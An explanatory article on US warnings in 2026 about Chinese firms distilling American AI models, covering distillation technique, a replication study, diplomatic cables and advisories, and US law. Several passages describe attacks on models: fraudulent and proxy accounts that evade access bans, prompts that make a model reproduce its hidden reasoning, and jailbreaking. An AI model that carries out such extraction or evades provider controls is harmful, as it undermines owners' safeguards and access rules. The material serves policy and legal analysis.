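# US government warnings to other countries about Chinese firms copying American AI models

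## Distillation and how it became a dispute between governments

Since April 2026 the United States government has warned other governments that Chinese companies are copying the capabilities of American artificial intelligence (AI) models. The State Department began on 24 April with a cable to its embassies, an official message not meant for publication. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), together with the government's cyber defence agency, CISA (short for Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), issued a public advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accusing six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Chinese embassy in Washington had called such allegations groundless in April, according to Mint's *US accuses Chinese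 AI labs of using 'unauthorized distillation'*.

Distillation, the disputed technique, means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). The three agencies accept that distillation is legitimate and useful in AI research, but they object to its covert, large-scale use on models whose owners forbid it.

### Closed and open-weight models

Most of the models concerned are large language models, programs that take text (the prompt) and produce more text in reply, one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. A model's responses depend on its weights, which are learned numbers. Kimi K3, the Moonshot AI model at the centre of the dispute in July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights, according to ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026).

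Developers set the weights in two broad stages. The first, pretraining, needs the most computing power. The developer uses thousands of specialised chips to adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The second, post-training, uses much smaller sets of chosen examples to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions, solves problems or writes code. Developers who distil another company's model usually use its outputs as examples for post-training.

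Outsiders can query a closed model but not download it. OpenAI's main GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed. The owner keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers reach the model through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts and receive answers by the thousand. Cloud providers and resellers also offer access. Each owner sets conditions on access. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts the training of competing systems without its permission, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Anthropic also limits the regions from which customers may use Claude.

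An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Users can run it on hardware of their choice and train it further, without an account with the developer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models are open-weight, and Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 as one of the largest such models.

A Chinese developer cannot download Claude, but it can question Claude if it gets access to an account. It can then use the answers to adjust the weights of a model it already has, without obtaining Claude's weights. If this student model is open-weight, people in any country can run it, which is why Washington has taken its complaint to third countries as well as to Beijing.

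### How distillation works

A developer who wants to distil a closed model starts with prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. Its software sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. The developer then removes duplicates and answers that fail a check, such as those with a wrong number or code that does not run. Often it keeps only answers with usefully detailed reasoning. The result is a set of prompts, each paired with a good answer.

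In the last step the developer trains the student on those pairs, usually by supervised fine-tuning. If x is a prompt, y the teacher's answer and p(y | x) the probability that the student would give that answer, training adjusts the student's weights to minimize the sum of −log p(y | x) over all pairs. This makes the student more likely to give the teacher's answers, and if the examples are varied enough, the student also gives similar answers to prompts outside the set. A developer that owns both models can also train the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. An outsider using an interface normally sees only the finished text, or at most a few of those probabilities.

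Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate way for laboratories to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models for customers. Distillation of a closed model is unauthorised when it breaks the owner's terms of service or uses access that the owner forbids. US officials also call this "adversarial" or "malicious" distillation. The training procedure is the same in both cases, which differ in who owns the teacher model, what the owner permits and how the developer gained access. The existence of a student model therefore does not by itself show whether anyone broke a rule.

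### An example from Shanghai

Academic researchers have described the whole process in print. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, November 2024), a paper written mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports an attempt to reproduce the abilities of OpenAI's o1 series, models that work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers took olympiad-level mathematics problems from public and private collections and discarded those that relied on images, lacked a labelled answer or asked for a proof. They kept problems with a numerical answer, which a program can check against the key.

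OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning from users and shows only a summary. Huang and colleagues therefore prompted the model to expand that summary into a long worked solution, according to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of attempts to reproduce o1. They said they had distilled the models strictly for research and, citing OpenAI's terms of use, would not disclose the work in full.

The researchers selected about 5,000 of the answers they had gathered, all containing reflection and self-correction. They translated these into Chinese with GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 question-and-response examples in English and Chinese. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an Alibaba open-weight model with 72 billion weights, on these examples and compared it with the unmodified version.

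| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General questions, Auto-J set | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| General questions, LIMA set | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Short factual questions, English | 10.58 | 10.41 |
| Short factual questions, Chinese | 47.08 | 45.76 |
| Questions containing a misleading answer | 89.70 | 92.65 |
| Safety, average of three sets | 94.3 | 93.0 |

The training examples were all mathematical, yet the largest gains came on general questions, which suggests that the student had learned a way of laying out answers. That result rests on 100 questions scored by three experts, so it is only an indication. Factual accuracy did not improve, and on another Chinese test it fell from 69.08 to 62.65. Huang and colleagues blame the longer chains of reasoning, in which the student sometimes wrote as if it had consulted a search engine and made up the results. The small drop in safety came from one of the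 three sets, and they attribute it to the lack of explicit safety examples in the training data.

The paper is better known for a separate experiment on another base model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B. After fine-tuning on answers distilled from OpenAI's o1-mini, that model solved 13 of 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, against 12 for OpenAI's o1-preview. The teacher, o1-mini, solved 21, so *Scaling of Search and Learning* cautions that the result does not show a student overtaking its teacher.

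### What a developer gains, and what it cannot copy

The company that built the original model bears most of the cost of distillation. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a Chinese team can ask an American model a difficult question in one expensive query, keep the answer, and train on it as often as it likes. The team pays for the query or a subscription and avoids much of the experimentation otherwise needed to find good training examples. Later industrial work follows the same pattern. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they then refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models.

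This saving is worth most to developers that lack chips, and US policy has made chips scarce in China. Export controls require a government licence to supply certain goods, software or technology to foreign recipients. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties to whom suppliers may not send controlled items without a licence. US rules already restrict the export of certain advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Distillation lets those companies draw on the results of computing that someone else has paid for, which is why it worries the officials who run the chip controls.

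The NSA, CISA and the FBI claim that distillation has let Chinese developers build models much faster and at lower cost. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, saying it leaves out the true cost of data acquired by distillation. DeepSeek has said that it trained its V3 model on naturally occurring data gathered by web crawling and did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI.

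But distillation does not replace pretraining. The Shanghai team could do so much with 10,750 examples because Alibaba had already pretrained a 72-billion-weight model, and the factual scores suggest that the examples added little to what that model knew. A developer without a strong base model would have to build one or use someone else's before distillation could help. Any developer also needs chips to fine-tune the student and run it for customers. Huang and colleagues urged laboratories to keep investing in advanced computing infrastructure.

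A student also tends to fall short of its teacher, because the developer collects answers only on the skills it has thought to ask about. In its April cable, the State Department argued that distilled models can match the originals on selected tests without reproducing their full performance. Huang and colleagues hold that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher. That is plausible for a student that only copies one teacher. It is less certain if the developer draws on several teachers and then continues with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards answers that pass a check. The student may then improve on problems that a teacher got wrong. The US agencies accuse the Chinese firms of drawing on several American models and trying to take the best capabilities of each.

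Distillation's share of China's progress is disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other records and found that distillation had spread from research into industry, but a count of documents cannot establish how much it contributed to any one model.

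### From a company's complaint to a diplomatic one

The dispute began as one company's complaint about its terms of service and became a subject of US diplomacy within 15 months.

- On 29 January 2025 Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) relayed OpenAI's statement to the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation by the Chinese start-up, and David Sacks, President Donald Trump's AI adviser, made the same accusation, as Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reported that day.
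- In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, while Google disclosed an attack on Gemini and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts.
- On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation in a memorandum to the heads of federal departments, numbered NSTM-4 in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026).
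- On 24 April 2026 the State Department sent its cable, which Reuters saw and described in The Straits Times' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, and told diplomats around the world to raise the matter with their foreign counterparts.
- On 22 July 2026 Kratsios alleged that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, a charge for which researchers said there was no evidence, as Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported the next day.
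- Also in July, at meetings in Chengdu, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection of American model outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property, and the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique.
- On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory, in which they judged that the six firms had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".
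- On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to advanced chips, in force from 19 November according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which requires a licence for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

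## The April 2026 cable, the September 2026 advisory and how such instruments work

In 2026, US officials pressed their complaint about distillation through a White House policy memorandum, a State Department cable to embassies, a démarche to Beijing and a public cybersecurity advisory. A démarche is a formal statement of a government's position or request, which its diplomats deliver to another government. None of these instruments legally binds a foreign government or company, and they differ in who writes them and who is supposed to act on them.

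| Instrument | Author | Audience | Secrecy | Legal force | What the recipient should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy memorandum (NSTM-4, 23 April) | Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Heads of US federal departments and agencies | Public | Sets policy inside the executive branch | Inform and assist US companies; look for ways to hold foreign actors to account |
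| Cable with talking points (24 April) | State Department | US embassies and consulates | Internal, though Reuters saw it | Instructs US diplomats only | Raise the matter with foreign officials |
| Démarche (to Beijing, April) | State Department, through its embassy | Officials of another government | Normally confidential | None for the recipient | Hear the US position, reply, and act if there is a request |
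| Cybersecurity advisory (8 September) | NSA, CISA and FBI | Organisations at risk, here mainly US AI companies | Public | None; it contains recommendations | Detect suspicious use, change the model's answers, exchange information |

ADST's *Demarching Orders* (2013), a set of recollections by American diplomats, uses the word démarche for the instructions that a capital sends to its embassy. The State Department's own manuals use it only for the approach that a diplomat then makes to a foreign official.

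### The White House memorandum

NSTM-4, the memorandum that Michael Kratsios sent to department heads, took effect the day he issued it. Memoranda in this series are routine administrative documents. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), issued on 21 July as NSTM-5, gave the same officials the administration's research budget priorities for fiscal year 2028. The White House publishes these memoranda, so foreign governments can read them, but they are addressed to US officials.

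Digital Policy Alert lists four commitments that Kratsios made on the government's behalf. Federal agencies would tell American AI companies about attempts at large-scale unauthorised distillation, including the tactics and actors involved. They would help the companies coordinate with one another against such campaigns, and would work with industry on best practices for identifying and countering them. The government would also "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

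That last promise is vague. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think tank's policy memo, criticises Kratsios for giving no detail of how the administration would hold anyone to account or of any plan for enforcement. He also left out the connection with semiconductor export controls and the chance that Chinese developers might rent advanced chips in data centres outside China. The Commerce Department's November rule has since restricted such remote access. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article by an advocate of sanctions, gives a more favourable reading, arguing that an open-ended threat, unlike a mandatory penalty, leaves the president something to bargain with.

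Kratsios did not name a company in the memorandum either, Defense One (2026) reported. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes his reference to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", none of which he linked to a particular developer.

None of the four commitments concerns other governments, but a bill already in Congress did. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 43 votes to none on 22 April, would require a diplomatic strategy for working with allies and partners to detect and prevent such campaigns. The Just Security article supports such a strategy because Chinese developers rely on intermediaries who supply proxy accounts, and Washington will need other governments' help to disrupt those who operate outside China. The State Department sent its cable two days after the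 committee's vote, without waiting for the bill to become law.

### From a cable to a conversation in a foreign ministry

The U.S. Department of State's *Using Diplomatic Notes* (2007), a chapter of its correspondence handbook, gives the procedure for démarches. Those rules date from 2002, and details may have changed since. *Good Offices and Demarches* (2012), a later State Department chapter for consular staff, still refers them to the same list of diplomatic terms.

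A démarche begins with a cable from Washington. Another part of the government may supply the content, as the White House or the Commerce Department might on AI, but only the State Department may instruct a post to deliver it. If another agency emails an embassy asking it to complain to the host government, the embassy should not do so unless the State Department has specifically authorised it. The department is also the senior US agency abroad, and its *Correspondence Handbook* requires other agencies that use its communications facilities to follow the department's standards. Foreign governments therefore hear a single position even when several agencies have an interest.

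The instruction cable should have five parts. The first is the objective, which is what the US government hopes to achieve by the démarche. The second sets out the arguments, along with expected replies and suggested rebuttals. A cable on distillation would need a rebuttal to the answer Chinese officials gave in Chengdu in July, that distillation is a standard technique of AI development. The third part covers pitfalls and the sensitivities of other bureaus and agencies as background. The fourth contains suggested talking points, which should be clear and conversational, and the fifth has instructions on any paper to leave with the foreign official.

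Unless Washington insists on verbatim delivery, the embassy may normally choose from the talking points and rearrange them to suit local circumstances. It also decides who delivers the message and which official receives it, unless Washington specifies a rank, as when the State Department instructs an ambassador to see the foreign minister in person. According to ADST, messages usually go to the relevant office of the foreign ministry, and to ministers and heads of state only in extreme cases. A warning about AI models might therefore go to a desk officer in one capital and a deputy minister in another, and the difference would reflect the embassy's judgement as much as Washington's priorities.

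At the end of the meeting the diplomat normally leaves a written summary. It may be an aide-memoire, an informal record with the official's title at the top and an American officer's initials at the bottom, or a "non-paper", which records the talking points as delivered. If the paper is classified, it must be marked with the countries that may receive it. The foreign official can circulate the text to colleagues. This matters for a subject like distillation, because the people who understand the technique are unlikely to work in the foreign ministry.

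The embassy then sends Washington a cable that gives the name and title of the person who received the démarche, reports the response, and describes any further action needed from the embassy, the department or the foreign government. These cables are the State Department's record of which governments objected, asked for evidence or offered to help. They are internal, so outsiders usually learn of such exchanges late, if at all. Reuters disclosed the July meetings in Chengdu only in November, citing people familiar with the discussions, in a report that NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

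### What the April cable contained

The State Department does not appear to have released the text of its April cable. The public account comes from Reuters, which quoted several passages in a report that The Straits Times carried. The department sent the cable to embassies and consulates and gave its diplomats the subject of "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation" of American models.

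The department's stated purposes were to alert other countries to the dangers of using models distilled from closed American ones and to prepare for "potential follow-up and outreach" by the US government. The warning was meant for governments, companies and others who might adopt a Chinese model. The passages that Reuters quoted contain no request that a government ban a model, shut down an account reseller or change its law. Judging by those passages, the department asked foreign officials in this first round only to take note and expect further contact, though the full talking points may have gone further.

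A longer version of the Reuters report, which Newsmax carried, helps explain why the warning went to third countries. DeepSeek's models were consistently among the most used on international platforms that host open models. Many Western and some Asian governments had already barred their institutions and officials from using DeepSeek, citing data privacy. American diplomats were therefore raising a new objection with some governments that had already restricted DeepSeek.

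The State Department mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, the same three firms that Anthropic had accused in February. This suggests that the department relied at least partly on company disclosures, though Reuters did not report what evidence, if any, the cable contained. Reuters' account did not mention Alibaba, StepFun or Z.AI, which the security agencies added in September. The department was more specific in this confidential message to its diplomats than Kratsios had been in public the day before.

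In other respects the two documents are similar. Kratsios had already argued that distilled models match the originals only on selected tests, and had warned that foreign actors could remove security protocols and the mechanisms meant to keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The State Department repeated these claims in almost the same words, so its diplomats were presenting a White House position abroad a day after its publication.

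The department said in the cable that it had sent "a separate demarche request and message" to Beijing. In the handbook's terms, a démarche request is the instruction on which the US embassy there would act. Governments use démarches to persuade, inform, gather information or protest. With third countries the aim was presumably to inform and persuade, while a message to the government of the accused firms looks more like a protest. The word "separate" leaves some doubt about whether the worldwide cable was also formally a démarche request. Either way, a diplomat who presents an official US position to the appropriate foreign official, on instructions from Washington, is making what the handbook calls a démarche.

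The date attracted attention because DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model, adapted for Huawei chips, on the same day. Reuters reported the coincidence without claiming a link. The memorandum of 23 April explains the timing at least as well, since a worldwide instruction would naturally follow a new White House policy.

Trump's planned visit to Beijing was three weeks away. Washington and Beijing had eased their long dispute over technology in October 2025, and Trump was expected to seek economic concessions from Xi Jinping, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A confidential démarche lets a government complain before a summit without forcing the other side to answer in public. That advantage was limited here because Kratsios had already published the general accusation, and Reuters reported the cable and the three companies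 it named in the same week.

### The September advisory as a document

In September the US government publicly named companies in an advisory, a form that security agencies normally use to tell network defenders how a group of hackers works and how to keep it out. The advisory is numbered AA26-251A because 8 September is the 251st day of the year. Like others of its kind, it describes the accused parties, their methods and the recommended defences.

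The agencies sorted many of the methods according to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking machine-learning systems, and described four that it did not yet cover. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a cybersecurity trade article, takes this as a sign that the government wants companies to treat distillation as hostile activity rather than a commercial dispute. The choice of agencies fits that reading. According to the announcement in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, the NSA released the document in collaboration with CISA and the FBI. The State Department is not among the authors. The NSA gathers foreign signals intelligence, CISA leads the protection of civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, and the FBI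 investigates crime and foreign espionage.

The advisory's first page is marked TLP:CLEAR. TLP stands for Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security organisations use to show how far a recipient may share information. CLEAR is the most permissive label, and the page includes the explanation "Recipients may share this information without restriction." A foreign ministry can therefore send the advisory to its own technical agencies, and an American diplomat can hand over a copy without asking for clearance. However, the US agencies that issued it could include only material they were willing to let the accused companies read. Beijing could also answer in public, and Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported its dismissal of the claims the next day.

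The advisory is mainly meant for American AI companies. The agencies recommend three immediate actions, all for these companies, which are to watch for suspicious use, alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share information with other providers. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice from the body that distributes security information to American water utilities, passed the advisory on for general awareness and noted that the mitigations were for AI developers. None of the three actions concerns foreign users of Chinese models, whom the State Department had wanted to warn in April.

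The executive summary mentions other governments once, where the NSA, CISA and FBI call for a coordinated response that includes information-sharing "spanning the U.S. Government, private industry, and allied nations". The agencies are describing what the problem merits, and they assign no task to any ally. Even the arrangements for American companies lack detail. SecureWorld notes that the agencies asked competing laboratories to share intelligence without specifying who would convene them or what legal protection they would have.

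The advisory refers to NSTM-4 and to National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI in national security work. SecureWorld regards it as the technical companion to NSTM-4, which seems right, because Kratsios had promised that the government would tell companies about the tactics and actors and help develop best practices, and the advisory contains both. A US embassy can use it as supporting evidence in a démarche, but the agencies did not write it as a message to foreign governments.

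### Co-signed advisories

No foreign agency signed the September advisory. Its text lists only three agencies as authors, and the NSA's announcement names the same three. By contrast, CISA and 26 other American and foreign agencies published the advisory of 27 August 2025 on Chinese intrusions into telecommunications and other networks, by the count in WaterISAC's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). That advisory had the same format and TLP:CLEAR marking. Its signatories included Poland's Foreign Intelligence Agency and Spain's National Intelligence Centre, according to the text that TripleHelix (2025) reposted on a security company's forum as *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide*.

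The August 2025 advisory dealt with hackers whom the security industry often calls Salt Typhoon. They broke into networks, including those of telecommunications providers, and altered routers to keep long-term access. The advisory, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (IC3, 2025), reports that the signatories observed this activity in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and elsewhere. The NSA linked the activity to several entities in China, including three companies that provide cyber products and services to the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army.

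A foreign signature can add evidence when the signing agency has done its own investigation. CISA (2025) described the August 2025 advisory as the product of investigations in multiple countries through July of that year. When agencies in several countries have examined their own compromised equipment, readers have less reason to worry that the account rests on one government's intelligence or serves one government's trade policy. But a signature does not prove that an agency investigated, and some of the 27 signatories may have relied largely on what their partners showed them.

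Co-signing also gives the warning a domestic sponsor. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published its own notice of the August 2025 advisory, explained that stolen data could help Chinese intelligence services track people's communications and movements, and urged Australian network defenders to start looking for intruders. Australian telecoms engineers therefore got the advice from the agency whose guidance they would ordinarily follow. Without a local signatory, a foreign government has to decide for itself whether an American document calls for action at home and which agency should take it.

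An agency that signs also publicly ties its government to an accusation against China, which Beijing may hold against it. The State Department's handbook provides for a joint note from two or more governments, the "note collective", but describes it as rare because it requires close relations among the signatories and recipients may resent it. Given these risks, signing shows Beijing and other capitals that a government accepts the accusation firmly enough to bear the consequences, which a polite reply to a démarche does not show.

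It is harder to get foreign agencies to sign an advisory about distillation. The companies that say Chinese developers copied their models are American, and they and their cloud providers hold most of the records of who queried those models. In 2025 a Polish or Spanish agency could examine compromised routers in its own country, but it has no comparable evidence about who has been querying Claude unless some of the proxy accounts ran through its territory. The recommended defences are also of little use to a country without a developer of advanced closed models.

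The absence of foreign names is therefore weak evidence that allies doubt the American account. Channels for a joint document did exist. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement on how AI was changing cyber risk, which the NSA (2026) lists beside the September advisory. When the American agencies announced the advisory eleven weeks later, they did not say whether they had invited those partners to sign it.

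## Whether distilling a closed model is theft

US officials have called distillation theft, but not consistently. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios condemned covert distillation "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology" when he accused Moonshot AI, Lawfare reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be possible when Chinese campaigns "cross the line into IP theft", according to a Wall Street Journal guide that Hindustan Times carried. His wording implies that some campaigns are not IP theft, but he did not say how to tell which are. The administration defended open-weight models in the same week. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let Washington act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting such models.

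The NSA, CISA and the FBI made a narrower charge in September, objecting to account misuse, proxy networks and attempts to get past the providers' controls, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, described the tactic as a violation of the American companies' terms of service, which is not ordinarily theft. Lee (2026) observes in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access to the teacher model and which contracts or statutes limited that access.

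### Four acts under one word

| Act | What the copier obtains | How it gains access | Main question in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights by intrusion | The model itself | Breaks into a server or uses an insider | Who did it, since the act is plainly illegal |
| Distilling through fraudulent accounts | The model's answers | False identities, proxies or other people's credentials | Whether evading a block is unauthorised access to a computer |
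| Distilling through a paid account against the terms of service | The model's answers | An account in its own name | Whether the owner can enforce the contract |
| Distilling an open-weight model under its licence | The model's answers, and the weights if it wants them | Downloads the model | Usually none |

The September accusations mainly concern fraudulent accounts and proxies. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) likewise treats industrial espionage and adversarial distillation as separate ways China pursues American capabilities.

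The table also shows how the Chinese firms' position differs from that of an American rival, which could open an account in its own name and then break a rule about training. Anthropic's terms prohibit Chinese companies from using Claude at all, so a Chinese developer needs a false identity or an intermediary before it sends its first prompt.

The argument that distillation is theft needs four premises:

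1. The outputs of a closed model, or the abilities they reveal, are property that the law protects.
2. The distiller had no right to the access it used.
3. The distiller copied what it obtained.
4. The owner suffered harm.

Officials usually argue for the second and fourth, on which their case is strongest. Most of the legal dispute concerns the first.

### Whether anyone owns the outputs

Copyright gives the weakest support for calling distillation theft. It protects expression, such as the text of a book or program, but not ideas, systems or methods. A distiller does not copy the teacher's software, and the teacher's answers have no human author. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that a prompt alone generally does not involve enough human contribution for the output to be protected. It also rejected arguments that the law should change to counter foreign competitors, including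 those who distil American models, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, adds a policy objection: if AI companies held copyright in their models' answers, they could control what people did with text that no one at those companies had written. He argues that patent law does not help the companies either, because distilling a model does not in itself use a patented method, and the leading laboratories have not claimed that it does.

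Trade secret law is more promising for the companies. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The litigator Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that the weights of a closed model easily qualify. It is harder to argue that the model's answers do, because the owner sends them to any customer who asks.

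For that reason, Sokhansanj thinks ordinary answers cannot be secret. Tishler sets out a theory on the other side, that the secret is the whole body of abilities the model has learned. The model learned them at a cost of billions of dollars, and the owner releases them only through controlled access. On this theory no single answer is secret, but someone who collects enough answers may acquire something that is.

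Both lawyers discuss *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a 2020 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public life insurance website in four days. The court accepted that anyone could look up a quote by hand, but held that taking so many by machine could count as acquiring the underlying database by improper means. Tishler thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to large-scale distillation. Sokhansanj disagrees because the case concerned a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code.

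His distinction seems sound on the first point. Compulife's database consisted of insurance quotes, so a rival with enough of them had much of the database itself. A distiller with millions of answers has examples of what a model does but must still train its own model.

How the distiller got the answers also matters. The 2016 Act counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret but expressly permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works. A developer that pays for access under its own name can argue that it did what any manufacturer does with a competitor's product, but that argument is harder to make for a developer that invents customers to get past a ban. Tishler considers it an open question whether breaching the terms of service alone would turn reverse engineering into misappropriation.

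The trade secret claim has grown stronger since the summer. In July Sokhansanj wrote that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full private reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that in September the US agencies described distillers getting a model to imagine and recount how it reached an earlier answer. Anthropic published a prompt that told Claude to output its earlier reasoning "exactly character for character", according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

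OpenAI alleged on 30 September that people linked to Moonshot had manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning in a visible form, as Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reported. OpenAI is an interested party, and a model asked to narrate its earlier reasoning may produce a plausible reconstruction instead of the original. Still, a provider that hides its model's reasoning has a stronger case for calling that reasoning a secret than for calling the answers it sells one.

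Courts have not yet decided whether distilling a closed model is theft. Sarah Tishler told the New York Times that it was not clear whether distillation is illegal, in remarks excerpted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. One company sued a competitor over trade secrets allegedly obtained by jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to ignore its restrictions, but the parties settled before a court ruled on the merits.

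### Whether the access was unauthorised

The main US statute against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which punishes access to a computer without authorisation or beyond what the user's authorisation allows. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their authorised access when they enter a part of the system that is closed to them, but not merely because they have a forbidden purpose for looking up information they are allowed to see. A customer who pays for an OpenAI account and trains a rival model on the answers has a forbidden purpose but has not entered a closed part of the system, so the CFAA probably does not apply.

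The argument that distillation violates the CFAA is stronger once the provider has cut the customer off. Sokhansanj points to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit appeals court upheld CFAA convictions of defendants who had extracted protected records from a public state website by entering other people's credentials to pass its authentication check. A distiller that returns under false names after a ban, or borrows someone else's login, resembles those defendants more than Van Buren. It is less clear whether the same reasoning covers a proxy that merely hides a customer's location, since the provider will have to show that its regional restriction worked as a barrier and not only as a contract term.

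Contract law is the most direct legal route. *AI distillation and the law*, an analysis from the Australian university publication Monash Lens, calls it the real battleground. Some lawyers who advise AI companies told the Wall Street Journal that American firms could sue Chinese rivals for breaching terms of service. They also warned that conclusive evidence would be hard to gather if a rival had used overseas middlemen, and that long court battles are of little use in such a fast-moving industry.

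A contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a reseller in a third country opened the accounts, its customer in China may never have accepted the American company's terms. Defendants could also argue that US copyright law overrides a contract claim that would, in effect, give a company exclusive rights over text that copyright does not protect. Even a company that won its claim would have proved only a breach of contract, for which the usual remedy is compensation.

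### Copying and harm

A distiller copies the teacher model's answers word for word into its training data, but the student model has its own weights, not a copy of the teacher's. This resembles learning from a rival's product more than duplicating it, which is why some legal specialists compared the process to an aspiring writer reading books.

It may also be difficult to prove that a company trained on the answers it collected. Developers routinely use other companies' models to check their own, and Tishler notes that this work also involves large batches of structured questions and stored answers. An accused company could say that it used the answers only for testing. The American provider can see the questions in its own records, but the evidence of how the answers were used is in the accused company's files.

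The companies can make a plausible case for harm. A competitor that spends less on development can undercut them, and an Anthropic executive said in July that distillation had helped China cut its lag from 12–18 months to about six to nine. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, thinks distillation may have helped Chinese firms earlier but is not the main reason for their recent advances. The amount of harm would affect the damages in a contract suit. It matters less under the CFAA, whose civil remedy covers the cost of responding to a violation and revenue lost through interrupted service, but probably not sales lost to a cheaper rival. Lawful competition can cause the same loss, so proof of harm cannot substitute for a missing property right.

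Under current US law, "theft" applies to stolen weights and may come to apply to extracting hidden reasoning. Fraudulent access can be illegal without being theft of the model. Breaking the terms of service through a paid account is a contractual matter. Congress could change this by defining the conduct by statute, as the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would.

### Moonshot and gpt-oss-20b

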